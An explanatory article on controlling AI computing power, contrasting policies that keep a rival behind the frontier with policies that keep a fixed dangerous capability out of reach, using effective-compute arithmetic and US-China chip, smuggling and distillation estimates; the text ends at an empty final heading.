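# Frontier-relative and fixed-capability goals for controlling AI computing power

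## AI chips, training and the means of controlling them

Controls on AI computing power are government limits on who may buy or use the specialised chips that developers need to build and run advanced AI systems. The best-known controls date from October 2022, when the United States cut Chinese organisations off from the chips most useful for AI and from advanced equipment for making them. The US government has revised the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026.

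Limits on AI chips can serve two different goals. A frontier-relative goal is to keep a named rival behind the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. A fixed-capability goal is to keep certain actors from obtaining a specified dangerous capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, however far the frontier has moved. How well a chip control serves either goal depends on how developers turn chips into capable models.

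### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the outputs. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so engineers measure them in operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute means both this arithmetic and the capacity to perform it.

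A single training run needs far more compute than producing a single answer, which is called inference, but a popular service produces billions of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites estimates from the chip designer Nvidia and from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing work. Inference has also become a way to raise capability, because "reasoning" models do better on hard problems when they run for longer.

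Capability has risen with training compute for as long as neural networks have dominated the field. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew less than a hundredfold over the same period. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more on ever larger clusters of chips.

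They had reason to expect a return, because for a given design and training method, a language model's error at predicting the next word falls along a power law as compute, data and model size grow. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. These regularities, called scaling laws, forecast overall error well but particular skills much less well. For example, a model may fail at three-digit addition while a slightly larger one succeeds. Some researchers attribute these jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a near miss. Others reply that many real tasks are also all-or-nothing, so the jumps matter whatever causes them.

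Training compute is also a poor measure of what specialised systems can do. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year.

### From dollars to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two factors that determine how much performance a developer gets for its money. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from those operations. Better network designs and training methods raise algorithmic efficiency, and a developer can apply them to old chips as well as new ones.

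Effective compute puts the two conversions into one figure:

effective compute = dollars × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

The product of the first two terms is physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given performance since a chosen base year. Effective compute is therefore the amount of compute that would have been needed to train an equally good model with the methods of the base year.

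This example assumes that a developer has $10 million to spend on one training run and that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations in the base year. The number of operations a dollar buys then doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for the graphics processors (GPUs) used in machine learning. Algorithms improve threefold a year, the low end of the range of estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The last column shows a developer who can get only the old chips, at the old price.

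| | Base year | Two years later, new chips | Two years later, old chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| Physical compute | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Algorithmic gain | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Effective compute | 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |

With new chips, the same budget goes 18 times as far, so the model that cost $10 million in the base year now costs about $560,000. Pilz and colleagues give a real example of such a fall in cost. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

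The developer with old chips has half the effective compute of the one with new chips, but nine times what the same money bought at the start. Denying new chips removed the hardware gain but not the algorithmic gain. The example assumes that both developers know the better methods. Published methods spread freely, but Sastry and colleagues expect the leading companies to grow more secretive about theirs, and developers who don't learn of an improvement can't benefit from it.

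### Why governments can control chips

Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which is hard to withhold once published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, but failed. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Capacity that one user is using is unavailable to others, and whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed on a datasheet.

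Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and such a site needs permits, a power connection and a very large building. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who finds one still does not know which models run there.

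Manufacturing gives governments their strongest means of controlling AI chips. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. New chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a country that loses access to this supply chain cannot quickly build another. A government with authority over a few of these firms can affect the worldwide supply of AI chips.

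That authority covers the flow of chips (the new ones that arrive each year) much better than the stock (those already installed in a country or a company's data centres). Refusing a shipment reduces the flow but leaves the stock unchanged. Barnett judges new production considerably easier to track than chips that manufacturers have already sold. New chips leave a few known factories, while sold ones pass from owner to owner and smuggled ones may not appear in any records. Large data centres still hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing capacity, which makes tracking easier.

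### How an export control works

An export control on chips combines a performance limit, a licence requirement, a policy for judging applications and a list of destinations. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers all four.

The performance limit uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Its definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

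TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers multiplied. Calculations on shorter numbers are faster but less precise, and multiplying speed by bit length puts calculations of different lengths on one scale. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 150 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers (2 × 150 × 16) or 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers (2 × 300 × 8). If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. Some slower data-centre chips, with a TPP of at least 1,600, also need a licence if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

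The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped an earlier measure after exporters complained that it didn't define "operations". The limit of 4,800 applies to a single chip. A computer that contains a controlled chip is also controlled, but the rule doesn't limit how much total compute a buyer can assemble. Ten thousand chips rated at exactly 4,800, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days, would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Pilz and colleagues think OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model whose training exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

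A company needs a licence to ship chips above the limit to a listed destination. If the review policy is a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them strong grounds to approve it, whereas under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two licensing policies for chip exports from the United States to China. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants must meet several conditions, including that total shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the amount US customers have received. A chip with a TPP between 4,800 and 21,000 therefore still needs a licence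 but may get one. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

Country group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that the licence requirement also covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever they operate. Customers can also use chips without owning them, because cloud companies rent out computing time over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a rule that responds to this. The rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

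Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume the exporting government can check who uses a chip after it is sold, and for what purpose, notice diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent compute or combining weaker chips. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. The November rule gives officials legal grounds to act against rented compute, but they still have to detect it.

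### Copying a trained model

Training produces a file of weights, which chip controls do not stop anyone from copying. The weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, take up about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Two years earlier, Sastry and colleagues estimated that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. By either estimate, an organisation that cannot train such a model can run one once it has the weights, by download or by theft.

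Deleting the original model does not delete its copies. Barnett argues that a developer could not prove to another government that it had destroyed every copy, even if it had, and that controlling a dangerous model after training would require monitoring even the small clusters able to run it.

Chips limit how widely anyone who obtains a model can use it. A few GPUs may be enough for a small group working on one problem, but a service with thousands of simultaneous users needs thousands of AI chips in a data centre. A country short of chips can therefore have a frontier model but be unable to offer it across its economy.

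## Two goals: staying ahead of a rival and keeping a capability out of reach

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separated two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems. These take ever more compute to train, so a government can concentrate on the few developers with the largest clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as enabling a novice to hack a power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The first system to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but later ones cost far less. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

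*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from terrorist groups and small pariah states. In reply, Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner concludes that chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of organisations that can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

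Toner's frontier targets cover more than rivalry between states. For example, a government might watch the leading developers only to learn how fast AI is advancing. The frontier-relative goal is narrower and is only to keep a named rival behind.

Regulators who set training compute thresholds face a similar choice. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) compares absolute thresholds, such as 10²⁵ operations, with "frontier-connected" ones, which might cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest trained so far. A developer that trains a 10²⁵-operation model every year always remains subject to the absolute threshold, but the frontier-connected one stops applying to it once another developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

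### The two goals defined

The frontier-relative goal is a ceiling on a ratio:

rival's effective compute ÷ leader's effective compute ≤ r

The policy restricts one named rival, and officials have to measure both sides' effective compute. If r is 0.1, the policy fails whenever the rival has more than a tenth of the leader's effective compute, however large or small the two amounts are. The leader can reverse a failure by building more. A government can also express the goal as a lag. A lag of 18 months means the rival has no more effective compute today than the leader had 18 months ago.

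The fixed-capability goal is a ceiling on an amount:

effective compute of every restricted actor < D

When the goal is to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, D is the effective compute that would be enough to train a model with that capability. The policy fails as soon as any restricted actor reaches D, so the outcome depends on whichever of them has the most compute. The leader's position matters only if the leader is one of them. A single failure may be permanent because a government can't confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model.

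Algorithmic progress affects the two ceilings differently. If the rival and the leader use equally good methods, the algorithmic gain multiplies both halves of the ratio and cancels out. The ratio then depends only on physical compute, which a chip control can influence directly. Nothing cancels in the fixed-capability condition, which becomes:

physical compute of every restricted actor < D ÷ algorithmic gain

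If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the amount of physical compute a restricted actor can safely have falls by two-thirds each year.

Both conditions are simplifications. An actor that reaches D still needs skilled engineers and suitable data, while one that downloads or steals a model can get the capability without reaching D. Officials also have to estimate D before anyone has trained a dangerous model, which is difficult because a model's particular skills are hard to forecast.

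Officials must also decide which compute to count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power would be wider, because the American chips were faster. But Harithas argues that national totals are the wrong measure, since China could concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the leading American developers. He estimated that China already had access to enough chips to match the largest US training cluster of the time, about 100,000 GPUs. A cap on China's total compute relative to America's could therefore hold even if the best Chinese model was as good as the best American one.

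### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect moves the curve left and the performance effect moves it up.

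Their model has three classes of actor, each with a constant budget:

- Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier.
- Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, make significant investments but don't try to lead.
- Compute-limited actors include individuals, academics and small collaborative projects.

At the start, neither the large investor, the secondary actor, nor the individual can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor has already reached by the time the secondary actor gets X. The large investor therefore stays ahead throughout, which is all a frontier-relative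 goal requires. A fixed-capability goal of keeping X from the secondary actor fails in the second round.

A report on AI trends from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimates how fast the access effect works. At the rates it describes, the cost of training a model of any given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, so a billion-dollar training run would then cost about a million dollars. The report also notes that an actor denied better hardware falls further behind in capability over time.

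In their model, Pilz and colleagues assume constant budgets, equal access to efficiency gains, and actors who can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, and frontier developers now publish much less about their methods. The third assumption understates how fast capabilities spread. A developer that releases the weights of a model with Capability X gives everyone that capability at once, including a rival that chip controls had kept behind.

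### A rival with frozen chips

Suppose a leader and a rival start with equal effective compute, which the table below sets at 1. A perfectly enforced ban then freezes the rival's stock for three years. The rival gains no chips from imports, smuggling or its own factories, rents none abroad, and loses none to wear. The leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Algorithms improve threefold a year, and both sides use the improvements.

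| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's physical compute | 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 |
| Rival's physical compute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithmic gain | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Leader's effective compute | 1 | 7.5 | 56 | 422 |
| Rival's effective compute | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Rival ÷ leader | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 |

After three years, the rival has about a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute, so a government that wanted to hold it below a tenth has succeeded. The rival is about 16 months behind, because the leader passed the rival's current level of 27 that long ago.

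The rival's effective compute has nevertheless risen 27-fold without any new chips. Whether the fixed-capability goal has failed depends on D. If a dangerous model takes 100 units, the rival won't have enough until early in the fifth year. If it takes 20, the rival reached that level during the third year, about 15 months after the leader did. To prevent this, the government would have had to remove more than a quarter of the rival's chips by the end of year three and two-thirds of the remainder every year after that, which an export ban cannot do.

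The leader's growth rate in the example comes from *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock of computing power eventually grows at the same rate. The compute used for frontier training runs has grown faster, at fivefold a year since 2020. A leader that kept up that pace would multiply the compute used in its largest run 125-fold in three years. The rival could partly compensate by devoting more of its frozen stock to one run.

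The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold, and counts better training data as well as better algorithms. Over three years, progress of twofold a year would multiply the rival's effective compute by 8, and tenfold a year would multiply it by 1,000. In both cases the rival would still end with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute. A government with a frontier-relative goal can therefore tolerate much uncertainty about algorithms, provided that both sides benefit equally. For a fixed-capability goal, the rate of progress could determine whether the capability stays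 out of the rival's reach for months or for many years.

Some evidence suggests that a rival without new chips could keep up in algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements and the compute used to develop them. It concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, whose existing hardware is probably sufficient. But the compute required is growing, and if the trend continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100 chips. A country with millions of AI chips could supply that with little difficulty, though a university would struggle to.

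A leader and a rival can benefit by different amounts from the same methods. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times larger. If other improvements also work better at scale, the leader gains more from them than the rival does. The rival would then have less than a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute, and its effective compute would rise less than 27-fold. But these experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating from them.

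### Variants of the two goals

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what US chip controls are for. This is partly because the same slogans can describe several different policies.

A government that wants to stay ahead may want the largest possible lead or only a sufficient one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations report *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the 2022 controls were meant to maximise the US advantage over China, and Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, spoke of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Such a policy has no target ratio r, so officials can never report that they have reached the goal, and every chip sold to the rival counts against it. If the goal is a sufficient lead, they can allow sales as long as the ratio holds.

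AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes a proposal from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, for the United States to approve chip exports only while its total AI data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. The commentary favours a ratio of about eight or nine to one. It estimates the current ratio at between nine and twelve to one, so officials could not say with confidence whether Moolenaar's condition was met. Estimates of Chinese production vary widely. For 2025, the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000.

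Policies also differ in whom they restrict. A frontier-relative goal can't apply to everyone, because somebody has to be at the frontier. A fixed-capability goal can cover one state, a list of states and groups, or the whole world. Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation measures against terrorists and pariah states, and deal with competition between the great powers separately. Refusing chips to China doesn't stop a terrorist group from buying or renting them in a country without restrictions.

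Barnett considers an agreement in which states would jointly prohibit all training above a compute threshold and check each other's compliance. The leader would also give up the dangerous capability, whereas an export control leaves it free to develop that capability. The threshold works only if advanced models need clusters large enough to monitor and models trained below it remain harmless.

A third choice is whether to limit what a rival's models can do or how many copies it can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models by concentrating its compute on a few high-priority projects. But China's smaller total supply of compute still limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

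Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips are available to run them. Limiting how many copies of a model a rival can run may therefore matter a great deal for its economy or army, even if both sides' best models are equally capable. Such a limit offers little protection against a small group that needs only one capable model to help with one weapon.

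### A rival past the danger point, and a leader that stops

A rival can be far behind and still be dangerous. In the frozen-chip example, with D at 20, the rival ends the third year with 27 units and the leader with 422, so the frontier-relative goal has succeeded but the fixed-capability goal has failed. Harithas makes a similar point with nuclear deterrence, in which a country doesn't need to match its opponent's arsenal. Continuing to withhold chips could widen the lead or limit the number of copies, but it could not take the capability away from the rival.

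Some people reply that the lead is what counts even here, because the leader can use its better models to defend against weaker ones. Toner accepts that this defense may work in some cases, but treats it as one part of a broader effort to prepare society before a dangerous capability spreads. Conversely, two states with equal effective compute, both well below D, would satisfy the fixed-capability goal but not the frontier-relative one.

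If the leader stops, the result depends on whether it stops only buying chips or stops training altogether. Suppose that after year three it buys no more chips but keeps training new models with the latest methods. Both sides' effective compute then triples every year, and the rival's stays at a sixteenth of the leader's. If the leader instead stops training, its best model remains one that took 422 units. The rival, still without new chips, goes from 27 units to 81 after one year and 243 after two, and passes the leader after two and a half years.

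A frontier-relative goal gives the leader a reason to keep developing AI. Harithas describes a strategy that pairs export controls with US industrial policy and foreign partnerships that increase the leader's own compute. Barnett warns that a state that slows its AI development unilaterally risks falling behind its rivals. Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of new capabilities.

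With a fixed-capability goal, the leader gains nothing by going faster. Its growth doesn't change D or the rival's chips, and any better methods it publishes bring the rival closer to D. Stopping would help to the extent that it slowed the discovery or spread of those methods, but it would not halt the access effect. Pilz and colleagues consider a case in which the leading developers correctly judge a model to be uncontrollable and decline to deploy it. Rising efficiency would still let more developers afford such a model, and one of them might deploy it.

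## Keeping a rival behind: why it depends on new chips

A government can keep a rival behind by restricting its access to new chips, even if the rival keeps the chips it already has. Frontier developers use more compute every year, so the chips installed today soon make up only a small part of the total. A rival that can't buy new chips therefore holds a shrinking share, and if it can't make, smuggle or rent enough to compensate, the gap widens for as long as the restrictions last.

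The United States and China are the main test of this argument. Figures from 2026 strongly support its first steps but support the last one less well, because Chinese developers still get a good deal of restricted compute despite the restrictions.

### How quickly old chips lose importance

The frozen-chip example assumes that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

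The world's total AI computing power, including old and new chips, grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 60 per cent of the total. A country that starts with 10 per cent and adds no chips has 4 per cent after one year, 1.5 per cent after two and 0.6 per cent after three. The share provided by old chips falls even faster for running AI agents, because world capacity for that work, on a measure that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold over the same year.

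Frontier training runs have also become too large for old equipment. RAND notes that the largest used two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands in 2025. It estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and expects the controls to hurt China more as clusters grow.

### Where the new chips go

Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly where they end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

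Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, so it isn't comparable with the 10 per cent.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company produced 800,000 chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

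Epoch AI combines number and speed into a total in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's TPP by that of an H100. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 per cent on the estimates most favourable to it. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba, compete with Huawei for the same scarce parts.

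The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units before US controls on its sale took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, which suits only part of the work of inference. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its actual output may well be higher, because that projection excludes chips with slower memory, which Huawei could keep making.

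Chinese memory makers are expanding fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a total compute advantage of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

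Huawei's chips are falling further behind in speed because their manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the best tools. Under US pressure, the Netherlands blocked sales of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's Rubin chip fits about 224 million. Huawei compensates by joining more chips together, and plans systems of 8,192 chips this year. Such systems need more power, and data moving between distant chips may be delayed on shared links.

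The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar result from more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would shrink relative to Nvidia's, from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

### Smuggled and rented compute

China gets far more compute from abroad than these production figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

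Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis say they think the trade has since grown to $11 billion or more in 2026, and that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million of them.

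Mismatched records are weak evidence on their own, because countries often record the same shipment differently and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. Nanos and colleagues use price to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which they consider plausible only if many of the units are AI servers.

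Rented compute is harder to count because the chips never enter China. Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres until the November 2026 rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that a US agency began mapping the practice after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Figures based on location count those chips towards the American total.

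Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) gives a rough idea of the scale by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the American total peaks at 7 times the Chinese total in 2027. If it shuts down smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200, the ratio that year is 12. Assuming the American total is about the same in both cases, those three routes would supply about two-fifths of the compute available to Chinese firms in the first case.

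### When the gap widens

The gap widens only if the ratio of the rival's new chips to the leader's new chips is lower than the same ratio for their old chips. After a few years of fast growth, the old chips hardly matter, and the ratio of their total stocks settles close to the ratio of their new chips.

The table below gives the ratio of American to Chinese compute. It starts from Epoch AI's shares of 72 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China, and American compute is assumed to grow 2.5-fold a year.

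| New compute reaching China, relative to new US compute | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 7 | 16 | 33 | 55 |
| 4 per cent | 7 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| 14 per cent | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 per cent | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

If Huawei were China's only source of new chips, the gap would triple in three years, because Huawei's output is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If smuggling, rental and licensed sales raise China's supply to 14 per cent of Nvidia's output, the gap doesn't widen, however far Huawei trails Nvidia. Enforcement therefore matters more than Chinese production for the next year or two.

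By 2030, Chinese chip production may matter as much as controls. Rhodium Group projects that strict controls would produce a ratio of 17 if Chinese factories expand slowly but only 5 if they expand quickly. With looser controls, the figures are 5 and 3. The United States would therefore be no further ahead under strict controls if Chinese factories expand quickly than under looser controls if they expand slowly.

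### How far Chinese models trail

A sevenfold gap in compute should put China about a year behind. In the frozen-chip example, the leader's effective compute grew 7.5-fold a year, so the leader had a seventh as much just under 12 months ago as it has now.

Most estimates of the actual lag are shorter. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more, on tests ranging from mathematics to long tasks for AI agents. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* gives an expected lag of three to six months. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, at the end of November 2026, that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

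Other measures show hardly any gap. Stanford researchers concluded in spring 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The website *US vs China* reports that Stanford put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percentage points.

A small gap in test scores can still be a lag of months. If the best American model gains three points on a test every six months, a Chinese model that is 2.7 points behind is more than five months behind. Scores on a test with a maximum also bunch together near the top, which makes a lead look smaller. If a government defines its goal as a lag in time, the relevant estimates are those in months, which disagree by a factor of three.

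National totals probably overstate the lag because, as Harithas argued, it depends on how many chips one laboratory can use. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. China could even take the lead if it concentrated its chips more fully than the Americans do, though it would have fewer left to run its models for customers. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone.

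### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only a customer's access to the strong model, not its weights. The new model can be trained in far less computing time than the strong one needed, because the strong model's developer has already done the experiments and the long training that produced good answers.

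Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, weakens the link between a gap in chips and a lag in capability. A follower that uses it trails by roughly the time it takes to query the leader's new model and retrain its own, even if the leader used many times more compute. Distillation works much less well for getting ahead, since the follower's model mostly learns what the leader's can already do. It also requires access, so followers can't use it to copy the leader's best model if the leader keeps that model private.

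Sources disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply training data. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also see other reasons for their progress.

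One of those reasons is better engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, yet V3 matched or beat Llama 3 405B, a leading open-weight model from the American company Meta. Epoch AI considers this ordinary algorithmic progress.

If distillation matters as much as the committee believes, chip controls alone will not produce the lag that the compute gap implies. American developers would also have to detect and block bulk copying of their models. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a CNBC report that the two measures together could widen the gap between leading models through 2027.

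### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

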